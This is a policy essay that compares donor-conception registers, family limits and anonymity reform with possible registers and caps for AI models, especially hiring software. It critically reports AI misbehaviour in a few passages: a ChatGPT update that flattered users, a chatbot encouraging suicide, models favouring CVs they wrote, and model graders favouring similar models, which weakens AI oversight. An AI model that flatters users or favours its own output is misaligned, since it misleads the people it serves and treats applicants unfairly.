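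The Netherlands created its algorithm register after tax officials, relying partly on a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government bodies which AI systems they had. They listed 433, including experiments, and only 5% of these were in the register.

Nobody could have worked out that figure from the register alone, so the auditors had to count the systems separately, much as Victoria checks clinics' reports against the births registry. Governments could do this every year by comparing their AI registers with purchasing records. Penalising bodies that don't register their systems would also help. A government department that leaves an algorithm off the register risks little more than criticism from a committee, whereas a British clinic that fails to report treatments could lose its licence.

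### Incident reports

The HFEA processed 1,064 reports of incidents and near misses from clinics in 2025–26, up from 929 the year before. The 15% rise may only reflect fuller reporting, but the HFEA knows which clinic sent each report and can investigate.

Much of the public evidence on AI failures comes from collections such as the AI Incident Database, which rely heavily on news stories. A chatbot that encourages someone to commit suicide may well make the news, but hiring software that wrongly rejects 300 people probably won't, because none of the 300 knows about the others.

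The AI Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring could qualify. California has had a similar deadline since January 2026, but only for critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models.

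Reporting duties work only if somebody notices the incident. A nurse may spot the wrong name on a dish of embryos, but no single rejected job application looks like a mistake. An employer would have to compare thousands of decisions to see a pattern, which it can do only if it has kept the right records.

### What an entry for one hiring system would contain

The Victorian Department of Health's guide lists the details that Victoria requires about donors whose sperm or eggs come from outside the state. The list is a good model for what a supermarket chain that uses software to decide which job applicants to interview should record.

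| Detail about a donor | Equivalent for the hiring software |
|---|---|
| Unique donor identifier | Product name and exact version, with the version of any general-purpose model it runs on |
| Name, address and telephone number | Supplier, employer and a named contact at each |
| Date and place of donation | Dates when each version was in use, and for which jobs and branches |
| Known genetic abnormalities | Known faults and the results of tests for discrimination |
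| Number of women who have given birth using the donation | Number of applicants scored, rejected, and rejected without a person reading the application |
| Donations to other clinics or doctors | Other employers using the same version |

The entry should also include the employer's settings, which have no equivalent in a donor's record. Two shops using the same version might reject very different numbers of people because one set the pass mark at 60 and the other at 80.

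The version number is the most important detail. Suppose the chain receives 12,000 applications between March and June. Version 4.1 scores the first 7,000 and version 4.2 scores the rest. In September the supplier discovers that version 4.2 marked people down for gaps in their employment. If the chain has stored the version number with each application, it can pick out the people with gaps whom version 4.2 rejected, perhaps 900 of them, and have someone reread their applications. If it hasn't, it must recheck everyone it has rejected since March, and it might well decide not to recheck anyone.

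The applicants' names shouldn't be public. Anyone could see the versions, dates and totals, but the employer would keep the list of names, and each applicant could ask for their own record. This would also avoid creating a large central database of rejected job applicants, which would attract hackers. The HFEA scores a cyberattack highest among its strategic risks.

Leaving the names with employers has the same weakness as leaving donor records with the Queen Victoria clinicians. Companies move, merge and go bankrupt. The law would have to specify who takes over the records when that happens and how long the new holder must keep them.

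Companion chatbots need less new record-keeping, because a user's account usually links the person to their conversations already. The operator would mainly need to log which model version was running on each date and any changes to its instructions. For general-purpose models, the most useful record would be a list of the products that run on each version. If a developer found a dangerous fault in one version, regulators could then see at once which banks, employers and companion apps were using it.

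### What nobody can recover

A register that opens in 2027 will not automatically cover job applicants whom software rejected in 2024. Investigators could still reconstruct part of what happened. Contracts and invoices show which employer bought which product, and suppliers' release notes give the dates of new versions. If the supplier has kept the old model and the employer has kept the old applications, investigators can rerun the software on them, although a general-purpose model may not give the same answer twice.

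Many employers delete rejected applications after some months, which is good for privacy. Often they will not have kept the scores either, and then nobody can establish which version of the system rejected which applicant. The applicants are unlikely to have kept any evidence themselves.

Lost records may be an even bigger problem for AI than for donor conception. Someone conceived in 1975 whose file has disappeared may still find the donor through a DNA test, but a rejection email usually contains no trace of the software behind the decision.

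Legislators could therefore start by requiring suppliers and employers, from the day a law passes, to keep their existing version histories, settings and test results. These records contain little personal information, so keeping them would do little harm to privacy. Parliament could decide later who may see them.

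## Limits on the number of families per donor

A donor limit sets a maximum number of children, women or families for one donor. It should stop clinics from exceeding that number, whereas a register only shows how many families have used the donor. The Warnock committee proposed a limit of ten children in 1984, and most European countries now have a limit or a recommendation. These range from one child in Cyprus and Malta to a recommended 15 families in Germany, according to a July 2026 position paper from the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), the main professional society in the field.

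### What a limit counts

A limit of 25 children per donor is reached at the 25th birth, even if some of the parents have frozen embryos from that donor and want a second child. A limit of 25 families lets those parents have another child, and at an average of 1.3 children per family it allows about 33 children. ESHRE prefers to count families, mainly so that parents can always use their remaining embryos. A limit on the number of women is similar, but it counts a female couple twice if both partners give birth.

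People often confuse these units. ESHRE gives Denmark's limit as 12 families, but the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026) gives it as 12 pregnancies. The Copenhagen Post's *Danish sperm bank abandoning home market* (2013), written when the limit was new, gives it as 12 children.

A limit can also apply to one clinic, one country or the whole world. Swiss law allows eight children per sperm donor but, as Swissinfo points out, doesn't specify whether that means eight in Switzerland or eight worldwide.

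| Place | Limit for one donor | Legal force | Who can fall outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 10 families | Binding on licensed clinics | Families abroad who use exported sperm |
| Netherlands | 12 families | Law since April 2025, with a national register | Families abroad |
| Denmark | 12 families | Binding, with the main duty on sperm banks | Families abroad |
| Sweden | 6 families | National rule | Swedish women who have treatment abroad |
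| Belgium | 6 families | Law | Families treated outside Belgium |
| United States | No national limit | Professional guidance suggests at most 25 births per 800,000 people | Anyone whose clinic ignores the guidance |

A donor could reach the limit in all five European countries and have children in 46 families without anyone breaking a rule. The American guidance is looser still. The United States has about 340 million people, or 425 groups of 800,000, so a donor whose sperm was used throughout the country could have more than 10,000 children without exceeding the guidance. It is meant to stop half-siblings from meeting by chance, and it makes some sense for that purpose.

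National limits can't keep the international number of families per donor low. ESHRE calculates that even if every EU country allowed only one family per donor, the total would be 27. *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context* (2025), a Dutch law article, concludes that the new Dutch law does not prevent mass donation across borders.

### Half-siblings who meet without knowing it

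The oldest reason for a limit is the fear that two children of the same donor will become a couple. Suppose a donor has k children, half of each sex, who grow up in a city with M men and M women of about the same age. If everyone pairs off at random, each of the k/2 sons has a (k/2)/M chance of ending up with a half-sister. Multiplying this by the number of sons gives the expected number of half-sibling couples:

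k/2 × (k/2)/M = k²/(4M)

With M = 100,000, a donor with 25 children produces about 0.0016 such couples, or one for every 640 donors like him. A donor with 200 children produces 0.1.

Eight times as many children therefore means 64 times as many couples among that donor's children. But this comparison overstates the benefit of a limit, because a clinic that uses each donor less needs more donors. For 1,000 births in the same city, 40 donors with 25 children each give an expected 0.06 couples, and five donors with 200 each give 0.5. For a fixed number of births, the total risk rises in proportion to the number of children per donor, rather than to its square.

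How far apart the children live also matters. If the 200 children grow up in ten such cities, 20 in each, the expected number of couples falls from 0.1 to 0.01. In an isolated town with 2,000 men and 2,000 women of the right age, 25 children would give an expected 0.08 couples. Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, keeps to two families per donor in practice.

Real couples don't form at random. Families who used the same clinic often live near each other, which raises the risk, but people who know they are donor-conceived can lower it by taking a DNA test. ESHRE reviews several models, finds that the risk is very low and concludes that it is no longer the main concern. That seems right for most places, and a local or national limit deals with the remaining risk.

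### Inherited disease

On simple assumptions, limiting the number of families per donor does not reduce the expected number of sick children. Suppose 1 donor in 1,000 carries a genetic fault that each of his children has an even chance of inheriting, and clinics need donors for 10,000 births. On average, five children will inherit the fault, however many donors the clinics use.

| | 25 children per donor | 200 children per donor |
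|---|---|---|
| Donors needed | 400 | 50 |
| Chance that at least one donor carries the fault | 33% | 5% |
| Children who inherit it from one carrier | About 12 or 13 | About 100 |
| Expected number of affected children | 5 | 5 |

The lower limit produces more frequent, small clusters, and the higher limit produces rare, very large ones. ESHRE likewise says that a limit does not change an individual recipient's risk or how common a disease is in the population.

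There are still good reasons to prefer small clusters. A hospital genetics department can trace and monitor a dozen children far more easily than a hundred in several countries. Parents might also reasonably want protection against a disaster even if the average stays the same, just as people insure their houses.

The table assumes that nobody learns anything about the donor while his sperm is in use. In practice, a sick child may lead the bank to withdraw him, though this comes too late if the bank has already sold most of the sperm. ESHRE notes that spreading a donor's use over time can help because doctors may discover the problem before he reaches the limit. There is also an argument for reusing a donor with fifty healthy teenage children, since he is probably a safer choice than a new one.

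### Hundreds of half-siblings

Many donor-conceived people want to find their half-siblings and are glad when they do. But studies that ESHRE reviews describe large groups of half-siblings as overwhelming and hard to manage, and some people said they felt mass-produced. The groups can also keep growing for decades, because banks can store frozen sperm and sell it later.

A donor's time is also limited. He could probably spend an afternoon a year with each of 25 children, but with 200 children, that would take up more than half the afternoons in the year.

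The evidence of psychological harm is thin, as ESHRE admits. Donors disagree about how many children are acceptable. In a 2020 survey of 233 active sperm donors in Denmark and the United States, 48.5% either accepted more than 100 children or thought the number didn't matter, while 18.8% wanted ten or fewer. These donors had already chosen to donate to a commercial bank, so they were unlikely to be the men most worried about numbers. Among 39 American egg donors at the same bank, 41.2% wanted ten or fewer.

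ESHRE recommends caution anyway, because donors choose to take part and the people conceived do not. This argument is sound, and it supports a worldwide limit better than the other two reasons, accidental relationships and inherited disease. For someone in Denmark, a half-brother in Spain is one more half-sibling but adds almost nothing to the risk of an accidental relationship. A lower limit also reduces the number of half-siblings a typical donor-conceived person has, but it does not change the average number of inherited diseases.

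### The donor with a cancer-gene variant

In December 2025 a group of public broadcasters coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published an investigation into a Danish sperm donor with the alias Kjeld. According to the EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), clinics had used his sperm to conceive at least 197 children. The European Sperm Bank in Copenhagen had supplied it to 67 clinics in 14 countries between 2006 and 2023.

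Up to 20% of the man's sperm cells carried a damaged version of TP53, a gene that normally protects the body against tumours. The rest of his body did not carry it. He was healthy and passed the medical checks, and ordinary genetic screening could not have found the fault. If one sperm cell in five carried it, about 40 of the 197 children would be expected to inherit it. By May 2025, doctors had described 67 of the children, ten of whom had cancer, and some of the children have died.

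Belgium's legal limit was six families, but 38 women there had 53 children from this donor. Danish clinics used his sperm to conceive 99 children, about half of them for women who lived abroad. At least 33 Danish families had children from him, which also exceeded the limit of 25 that the authorities recommended at the time. The sperm bank blamed poor reporting by clinics, weak systems and patients who travelled for treatment.

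Under a worldwide limit of 15 families, this donor would probably have had about 21 children, of whom about four would have inherited the variant. The other families would have used different donors, some of whom might also have carried genetic faults, but another fault this serious would have been very unlikely.

Warnings also reached families slowly. AFP's *Nearly 200 children conceived from sperm donor with increased cancer risk* (2025) reports that the bank learned in April 2020 that a donor-conceived child with cancer carried a mutation. It did not finally block the donor until late 2023, when it alerted authorities and clinics. One French mother heard nothing until June 2025 because her Belgian clinic had lost her file while changing computer systems. A member of a group of 16 parents in Scandinavia said about half of them had received no warning. The EBU reports that the bank refused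 to tell researchers the total number of children, citing the donor's privacy.

Later reporting raised the count to at least 211 (Westmark, 2026, *Denmark admits failures in sperm bank inspections*). It also drew attention to the Danish Patient Safety Authority, whose chief physician had described compliance with the limits as "a trust-based system". A review of 373 inspection reports going back to 2013 found only three that explicitly documented spot checks on donor limits. The European Sperm Bank had itself reported 81 cases of donors exceeding the 12-family limit.

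In October 2026 the authority admitted that it had also failed to carry out the on-site inspections that Danish law requires after serious incidents. It had already reported the European Sperm Bank to the police, according to B.T.'s *Styrelse erkender mangelfuld kontrol med sædbanker* (2026). The health minister ordered a further investigation, due by the end of January 2027. Norway's health directorate did not know whether Norwegian clinics had used any of the 81 donors (Hole, 2026, in *Sædbank-skandalen*).

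Denmark had a similar case in 2012, when it emerged that a donor with NF1, a hereditary disease that causes tumours on nerves, had fathered 43 children despite a limit of 25. Nine of the children had inherited the disease, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Sperm bank reported to police* (2012). Denmark then cut the limit to 12 and made sperm banks, rather than clinics, responsible for complying with it. Cryos International, the country's other large bank, objected that it couldn't control what clinics did with its sperm and announced that it would stop supplying Danish clinics.

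Cryos had a point, since only the clinic knows whether a patient has become pregnant. But a bank knows how many clinics it has supplied, and it can refuse to send them more sperm until they report back. Denmark's mistake was to lower the limit without making sure that anyone checked whether it was followed.

A second case followed in the summer of 2026. Cryos had supplied 24 countries with sperm from a donor who had a probable disease-causing variant in another gene, COL3A1. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* reports that the sperm led to 53 children in 39 Belgian families, almost the same numbers as in the TP53 case. Twelve Belgian centres used the sperm, and two exceeded the limit of six women. The other ten may each have stayed within the limit, although the national total was more than six times the limit.

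### Mass donors in the Netherlands

From 1992, Dutch guidelines recommended a maximum of 25 children per donor. In April 2025 a law replaced the guidelines with a binding limit of 12 families per donor and introduced a national register and codes for donors and mothers. The register covers treatment back to 2004, and its first data showed that at least 85 donors had each fathered more than 25 children, according to Progress Educational Trust's *At least 85 mass sperm donors discovered in the Netherlands*.

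Some men registered with several clinics, which could not see each other's records. Some clinics exchanged sperm without proper paperwork, and others knowingly went over the limit. A spokeswoman for the Dutch gynaecologists' association apologised on behalf of the profession (Dutch News, *At least 85 mass donors implicated in fertility clinic scandal*, 2025).

The largest known group came from one clinic in Leiderdorp. Dutch News' *Fertility clinic used sperm from same donors hundreds of times* (2025) reports that the clinic used 36 donors for more than 1,200 children and over 900 mothers between 2006 and 2017. On the website of its owner, TFP Fertility, the clinic attributes this to a former owner's decision to read "25 children" as "25 families".

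The figures fit this explanation rather well. Thirty-six donors with 25 families each makes 900 families, and 1,200 children among 900 mothers is about 1.3 each. This does not excuse the clinic. According to the gynaecologists' association, the NVOG, the clinic said it had reported nothing to the inspectorate because its contracts with parents and donors set the maximum at 25 families. The NVOG replied that clinics should follow the guidelines. The episode suggests that a large breach can result from changing one word in a rule, as well as from losing count.

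A register would have exposed the problem much earlier, but it covers only treatment that clinics report. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a donor to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children, through private donations as well as clinics.

### The price of a low limit

Parents can already buy a lower limit. The EBU found that ten portions of sperm from a donor reserved for one family cost at least €39,000 at the European Sperm Bank and around €50,000 at Cryos. Without a family limit, ten portions started at just over €6,000 at the European Sperm Bank. Most of that bank's donors have a worldwide limit of 75 families, but it offers some with a limit of 25 in certain countries. Cryos told reporters that it had no worldwide limit.

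These prices don't mean that a legal limit of 15 families would make treatment unaffordable. Suppose a bank spends €15,000 on finding and screening each donor it accepts. That is €200 per family if 75 families share the cost, and €1,000 if only 15 do. The extra €800 matters to someone paying for several treatments, but it is small compared with the €33,000 premium for exclusivity. Most of that premium presumably compensates the bank for sales it gives up.

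Finding enough donors may be harder than paying for them. The European Sperm Bank says it accepts only 3–5% of applicants, according to CNE's *EU states push for cap on cross-border sperm donation*. If a limit cuts the number of families per donor by four-fifths, the bank needs five times as many approved men to serve the same number of patients. ESHRE warns of longer waits and of more people turning to unscreened private donors.

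### Proposals for a European limit

ESHRE therefore proposes an immediate EU limit of 50 families per donor, which would fall in stages to 15 or fewer while researchers monitor access to treatment. Banks would also stop supplying new families 20 years after a donor's first donation. Countries with stricter limits would keep them, and donors could set a lower number for themselves.

The proposal also deals with missing birth reports. A bank would count every family that receives sperm as if it had a child, and would free that family's place under the limit only after learning that no child was born and no frozen embryos remain. Many banks already do this by selling "pregnancy slots". The rule would give clinics a reason to report, because an unreported failure takes up a place another patient could use.

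Fifty families would still mean roughly 70 children if they had as many children per family as in the TP53 case. In *Why 50 families is still too many* (2026), the Donor Conception Network, a British charity for families, argued that the figure was too high. Most of the 45 responses to ESHRE's draft supported a final limit of 15 or lower, with sperm and egg banks as the main exception. The European Sperm Bank says it has long favoured an international cap, but that does not mean it would welcome this one.

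In 2025 the ethics councils of Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland jointly called for an international limit, and eight EU health ministers raised the subject. Norway was also seeking an international limit in September 2026, but the EU had not adopted one by then. New European rules that take effect in August 2027 will make sperm banks keep registers to check compliance with national limits, but they set no international limit. ESHRE thinks the European Commission could add one under the same law. A worldwide limit would need a treaty, which would take far more political effort and be hard to enforce.

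### Many services on one model

A general-purpose model used in hundreds of products resembles a donor with hundreds of children. Because the products share one source, a fault in the model can appear in all of them at once, which is known as correlated failure.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, then began withdrawing it within days. Millions of people were using the same faulty version, and those who wanted support for a bad decision could get it.

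Hiring shows why the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose ten employers use software that wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants, and a suitable applicant applies to all ten. If the systems make mistakes independently, the chance of ten wrongful rejections is practically zero. If all ten employers use the same model with the same settings, the chance is 5%, so 500 out of 10,000 suitable applicants would get no interview anywhere. The average number of wrongful rejections per applicant is 0.5 in both cases, just as the expected number of sick children was the same under both donor limits.

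Buying AI models from different suppliers may protect against shared errors less than one would hope. Two donors at different banks can be brothers, and a buyer of AI models has even less chance of discovering a similar connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) tested more than 350 models, using two public sets of test results and a CV-screening task. In one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar ones even when they came from different companies.

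Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. When one model graded another's answers, it also favoured models similar to itself. A company that uses a second model to catch the first one's errors may therefore catch fewer than it expects.

When a model screens a CV that it also wrote, the situation is roughly equivalent to half-siblings meeting. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had models choose between CVs, and the models tended to prefer those they had written. In simulations covering 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own CVs. If one model writes 60% of CVs and screens 60% of vacancies, it will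 screen its own CVs in 36% of cases. As with donors, the number of such cases grows with the square of the model's share.

These experiments measured how models behave on tests and in simulations. They don't show how many real people have been rejected from every job they applied for because of one model. Finding that out would take records from many employers, the kind a register could require.

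### What a government could count and cap

Governments already count how many people use digital services. The EU's AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk. Under a separate EU law, online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users have extra duties. In both cases a large number of users brings more scrutiny, but the company may keep adding users.

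Real caps are rarer. In the United States, a bank generally may not buy another if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but it may grow past 10% by attracting customers. Lawmakers were evidently reluctant to make a successful bank turn people away, and they would probably feel the same about a successful chatbot.

Several caps are possible for AI, and they deal with different harms:

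| What to cap | Harm it could limit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One model's share of job applications in an occupation or region | The same person losing every job | Employers may not know which model their software contains |
| Number of products on one model version | One fault spreading through many industries | A developer can split one version into several |
| New users per week after a major change | Harm before anyone notices a fault | Improvements also arrive more slowly |
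| Essential services with no tested substitute | Hospitals, banks and others failing together | Keeping a substitute ready costs money |

Choosing the unit to count would cause at least as much trouble as it did in Leiderdorp. If the law caps "one model" at 20% of applications, a supplier could sell three slightly different versions, each handling 20%. A workable rule would count every system built from the same underlying model as one, unless tests showed that their errors differed. A customised version that an employer pays for would not automatically count as a separate model.

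The right area for a cap to cover also depends on the harm. A warehouse worker in Leeds mostly applies to employers nearby, so a hiring model's local share matters more than its share of the world market. A security flaw that lets attackers take over a model matters wherever that model is used. A national cap would be a reasonable answer to the hiring problem but, like Belgium's limit on families, would be a poor answer to a security flaw that arrives from abroad in many products.

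### A few good models or many weaker ones

The obvious objection to any of these caps is that some models are better than others. Suppose the best model has a 1% chance each year of a serious fault that affects everyone who uses it. The alternative is twenty weaker models, each with 5% of users and a 5% chance of such a fault. If a cap forced people off the best model and onto the weaker ones, five times as many users would suffer a fault in an average year, 5% instead of 1%.

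In exchange, it would make a general breakdown almost impossible. If the twenty models fail independently, the chance that half or more fail in the same year is about one in 90 million. With the single model, there is a 1% chance each year that everyone has the fault. But the findings of Kim and colleagues weaken this argument for diversity, because if the twenty models share a hidden flaw, users get the weaker models without much of the protection.

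Good testing doesn't remove the risk either. The Danish donor passed every check, and a model can pass thousands of tests and still fail on a kind of question that nobody tried. Developers can correct software for every customer at once, which makes concentration less dangerous when someone notices a fault quickly but helps little while the fault stays hidden.

For most uses, a limit on total users would probably do more harm than good. If a customer-service chatbot gives some bad answers one afternoon, the company can apologise. Where a simultaneous failure would be intolerable, as in payments or emergency calls, regulators would do better to require a substitute and make the operator practise switching to it. The substitute could be a simpler program or a room of trained staff, since either is less likely than another AI model to share the fault.

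The case for capping any one model's share is strongest in hiring, because an applicant whom one model misjudges needs somewhere else to apply. Even there, employers might achieve much of the same result more cheaply by having a person read a random sample of the applications that the software rejected, say one in ten. Someone rejected by the software at ten employers would then have about a 65% chance of having had at least one application read by a person.

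Companion chatbots need a limit on how quickly changes reach users more than a limit on how many users they have. An operator could release a major change to 10,000 adult users, wait a month and look for signs of harm before giving it to everyone else. Utah similarly relaxes doctors' supervision of its prescribing system in stages. Waiting works better for chatbots than it did for donor sperm, because flattery or bad advice can show up within weeks, while the first tumours took years to appear. A month would still miss slower harms, such as growing loneliness.

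## Ending donor anonymity for future donations

Donor-conceived people may be unable to find out who their donor was even where the law limits the number of families per donor and requires a register. From 1991 the HFEA had to record each British donor's identity, but the 1990 Act did not let the people conceived learn it. Ending anonymity required a separate reform, which most countries that adopted it applied only to people who donated after a set date.

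### Anonymity, secrecy and identity release

Donor anonymity is different from secrecy within the family, where parents do not tell the child about the donation. Parents may tell a four-year-old that a donor helped them, even if they do not know who he was. A couple may also use sperm from the husband's brother and never tell the child, and a law against anonymous donation would not change that.

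In identity-release donation, the parents don't learn who the donor is, though they may get a description, and the person conceived can ask for the name once mature, as *The Child’s Right to Know Versus the Parents’ Right Not to Tell* explains. Nobody sends the name automatically, and the donor has no duty to meet anyone. Some donors would like more contact than this. Frith and Nordqvist (2026), in *What the evidence tells us*, found from 88 interviews that egg donors in particular could feel connected to mothers they had never met. Some donors chose an ongoing relationship with the family instead of waiting 18 years. (Consumer DNA tests also let many people find a donor early.)

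### Laws that start on a set date

Sweden was the first country to require identity release. Four of the best-known reforms differ mainly in what they let parents know:

| Place | Applies to donations from | When the person conceived can get the name | What parents can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | March 1985 | When sufficiently mature, usually 18 | Nothing about the donor |
| Victoria | January 1998 | 18 | A description; the name if the donor agrees |
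| Netherlands | June 2004 | 16 | A description, such as occupation and hobbies |
| United Kingdom | April 2005 | 18 | A description without the name |

These reforms apply only to people who donate after the law takes effect. A man could donate anonymously in London in March 2005 but not a month later. Donors in both months knew the terms when they agreed to them.

One drawback is that the benefits arrive very late. If the reform puts donors off, clinics will notice within months, but the first people with a right to learn their donor's name must grow up before they can use it. Ministers who pass such a law are likely to face complaints about waiting lists long before they get any credit for it.

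Britain's reform followed a change in opinion and a court case brought by Joanna Rose, who was donor-conceived. In 2002 the court accepted that the right to respect for private and family life covers information about a biological parent. A public consultation around the same time also showed support for ending anonymity, according to *Donor conception, direct-to-consumer genetic testing, choices, and procedural justice*. The government made the regulations in 2004.

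*Absence of laws regarding sperm and oocyte donation in Japan* (Hibino and Allan, 2020) lists Austria, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland among the other countries that have ended donor anonymity. Of the 15 jurisdictions that Ishii and de Miguel Beriain (2022) compared in *Shifting to a model of donor conception that entails a communication agreement*, China, France, Italy, Japan and Spain still required or upheld anonymity. France ended it for new donors later that year.

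### The argument for a right to know

The argument for these laws is that people have a strong interest in knowing their origins, and that donors, parents and clinics have no right to waive it on their behalf. A promise of anonymity does this, so on this argument the law should prohibit such promises.

Philosophers disagree mostly about the first step. Ravitsky (2017), in *The right to know one's genetic origins and cross-border medically assisted reproduction*, defends it by arguing that ignorance of one's genetic origins does harm, for example when a patient unknowingly gives a doctor the wrong family's medical history. She admits that the evidence of psychological harm is scant and inconclusive, but she also argues that knowing is a basic right, whether or not ignorance makes anyone unhappy. Without the information, people can't decide for themselves how much their genetic relatives matter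 to them, as most others can.

Mary Warnock, whose committee had recommended anonymity, came to hold a similar view about secrecy. In a passage Ravitsky quotes, she said she could not show that children who know they were donor-conceived are happier, but believed that those who aren't told "are being wrongly treated".

Ravitsky also distinguishes three things a donor-conceived person might want: medical information, a story about where they came from, and the chance of a relationship with the donor. Only the chance of a relationship clearly requires the donor's name. A clinic could provide the medical information and the story through an updated medical file and a long letter from the donor. Someone who accepts the right to know could therefore still defend anonymity, unless that right includes the chance to seek a relationship.

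The philosopher David Velleman makes a stronger claim, that people who know no biological relatives lack a kind of mirror for understanding themselves. Groll, in *Well-being, gamete donation, & genetic knowledge*, doubts that everyone needs such a mirror, because research suggests that donor-conceived children and their families generally do well. In one study he cites, 34% of donor-conceived people who knew about their conception felt indifferent to it. In another, 82% hoped to be in contact with the donor some day.

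Groll's own argument assumes much less. Many donor-conceived people care a lot about who the donor is, and their interest is neither immoral nor trivial, unlike his own interest in peeling the labels off beer bottles. Parents should help their children satisfy interests of this kind, so they have a weighty reason to choose an identity-release donor. *What do we owe our genetic relatives* similarly favors talk of significant interests over talk of a right.

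This seems the most convincing version of the first step, because it is compatible with the finding that many people don't care. But Groll addresses parents, not legislators, and parents can have weighty reasons to do things that no law requires, such as reading to their children. The second step, which has to justify a ban, is strong. Two parents can't normally sign away their child's right to financial support, for much the same reason.

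The case for ending anonymity also faces a philosophical puzzle, the non-identity problem. The child of an anonymous donor would not exist if her parents had used a different donor, so she can't easily complain that anonymity left her worse off. Groll leaves the puzzle aside, but assumes that parents have some reason to prefer the child who is likely to have the better life. The puzzle applies only to choosing a donor, so it gives officials no reason to withhold a recorded donor's name from a donor-conceived adult who asks for it.

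### Privacy, family life and supply

Donors have a legitimate interest in privacy, but a law that applies only to future donations largely protects it. A man who doesn't want a stranger to write to him in 18 years can decide not to donate. The privacy objection is much stronger when a government changes the terms after someone has donated.

The objection from family autonomy is that parents should decide what role, if any, a donor has in their child's life. Roth argues in *Anonymous Versus Open Donation and Queerness as Political*, a reply to Groll, that the perspective of LGBTQ+ families undermines the case against anonymous donors. A mother with no genetic link to her child might understandably dislike a law that treats genetics as especially important. But identity release gives the donor no parental rights and requires nothing of the family while the child is growing up. In *Donor conception*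 (2013), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics tries to weigh everyone's interests because it finds the language of rights too adversarial for family relationships.

The objection about supply is the most practical. If men stop donating, some couples will never have a child, and others may turn to unscreened donors they find online. Unlike the other objections, this one can be tested by counting donors.

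### Whether British donors disappeared

There were good reasons to worry that ending anonymity would reduce the number of donors. *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men* cites a study in which over half of 43 British sperm donors said they would stop donating if they lost their anonymity. In Hansard's *Sperm donors* (2004), the health minister Melanie Johnson predicted that donor numbers would fall at first and then recover, as they had in other countries.

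The figures below up to 2010 are the HFEA's, as copied in *Banning egg and sperm donor anonymity does not result in a drop* (2012), a post by the Donor Sibling Registry, an American organisation that connects donor families. The last two rows come from the HFEA's latest statistics.

| Year | New sperm donors | New egg donors |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 419 | 806 |
| 2000 | 323 | 1,241 |
| 2004 | 239 | 1,107 |
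| 2005 (reform in April) | 272 | 1,023 |
| 2006 | 303 | 803 |
| 2008 | 405 | 1,167 |
| 2010 | 480 | 1,258 |
| 2014 | About 650 | About 1,480 |
| 2024 | About 800 | About 1,570 |

Donor numbers contradict the prediction that donors would disappear. The number of new sperm donors rose in the year of the reform and doubled by 2010. The number of egg donors fell by 27% between 2004 and 2006 but had recovered by 2008. The HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) identifies the reform as the likely cause of that temporary fall.

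The reform may still have done damage. The choice of starting year strongly affects any comparison, because 2004 was a low year. Hansard's figures, which run from April to March, show new sperm donors falling from 437 in 1994–95 to 222 in 2002–03, before the government announced the change. One reason was ICSI, a technique in which laboratory staff inject a single sperm into an egg. It let many infertile men have children of their own, so clinics needed fewer donors. Someone who compares 1996 with 2006 will therefore blame the reform for a fall that had mostly happened already, while comparing 2004 with 2010 may lead them to credit it with a recovery that had other causes.

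Even the number of donors is uncertain. The Progress Educational Trust reported in 2009 that the HFEA had counted 284 new sperm donors in 2008, but a later figure for that year is 405. The later figure may include donors whom clinics registered late, or more donors whose sperm came from abroad.

The number of donors is also a poor measure of how many patients they can help, because donors differ in how many families they accept. Two men who each accept ten families can help more patients than ten men who each accept one. The same report found that donors were less willing to let several families use their sperm.

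Two clinicians writing for the Progress Educational Trust a few years after the reform argued that reassuring stories came from a few large clinics with money to spend on recruitment. Most small clinics bought sperm from the large ones, and the price had risen about eightfold. Between 2004 and 2006, the number of donor insemination patients fell by 30% and treatments by 41%, so the average patient received about 16% fewer treatments. In a British Fertility Society survey, 94% of clinics found sperm harder to buy, 74% reported longer waiting lists and 9% had closed their donor insemination service. The clinicians' own clinic had fallen from 80–100 treatments a year to six.

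*Sperm donor recruitment, attitudes and provider practices* compares the five years before the reform with the five years after it at another clinic. Treatments with donor sperm fell from 1,004 to 403. The fall was in treatments using sperm from elsewhere, which dropped from 885 to 244, while those using donors the clinic had recruited itself rose from 119 to 159.

*The UK's gamete donor 'crisis'* (Blyth and Frith, 2008) criticised the evidence that the reform had caused a dramatic decline in donors and called for more active recruitment. Both sides seem partly right. The shortage was real, especially at small clinics, but much of it may have arisen because few clinics had ever learned to recruit donors.

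### Imported sperm and the men who donate now

Much of the later growth came from abroad. In 2010, 22% of newly registered sperm donors had donated in other countries. By 2024 the share was 57%. The number of new donors in Britain had stayed at around 300–400 a year for a decade. Torjesen (2014) reports in *Clinics are importing more foreign sperm to meet UK demand for IVF* that clinics found importing sperm easier than recruiting British donors.

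Donors of imported sperm must also agree that the people conceived can learn their names. Enough men in Denmark and the United States accept this condition to supply British clinics, so the imports don't prove that identity release drove British men away, and the condition can't be the whole problem. Commercial banks abroad may be better at finding donors. Screening also limits supply, as the title of the HFEA's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors* indicates.

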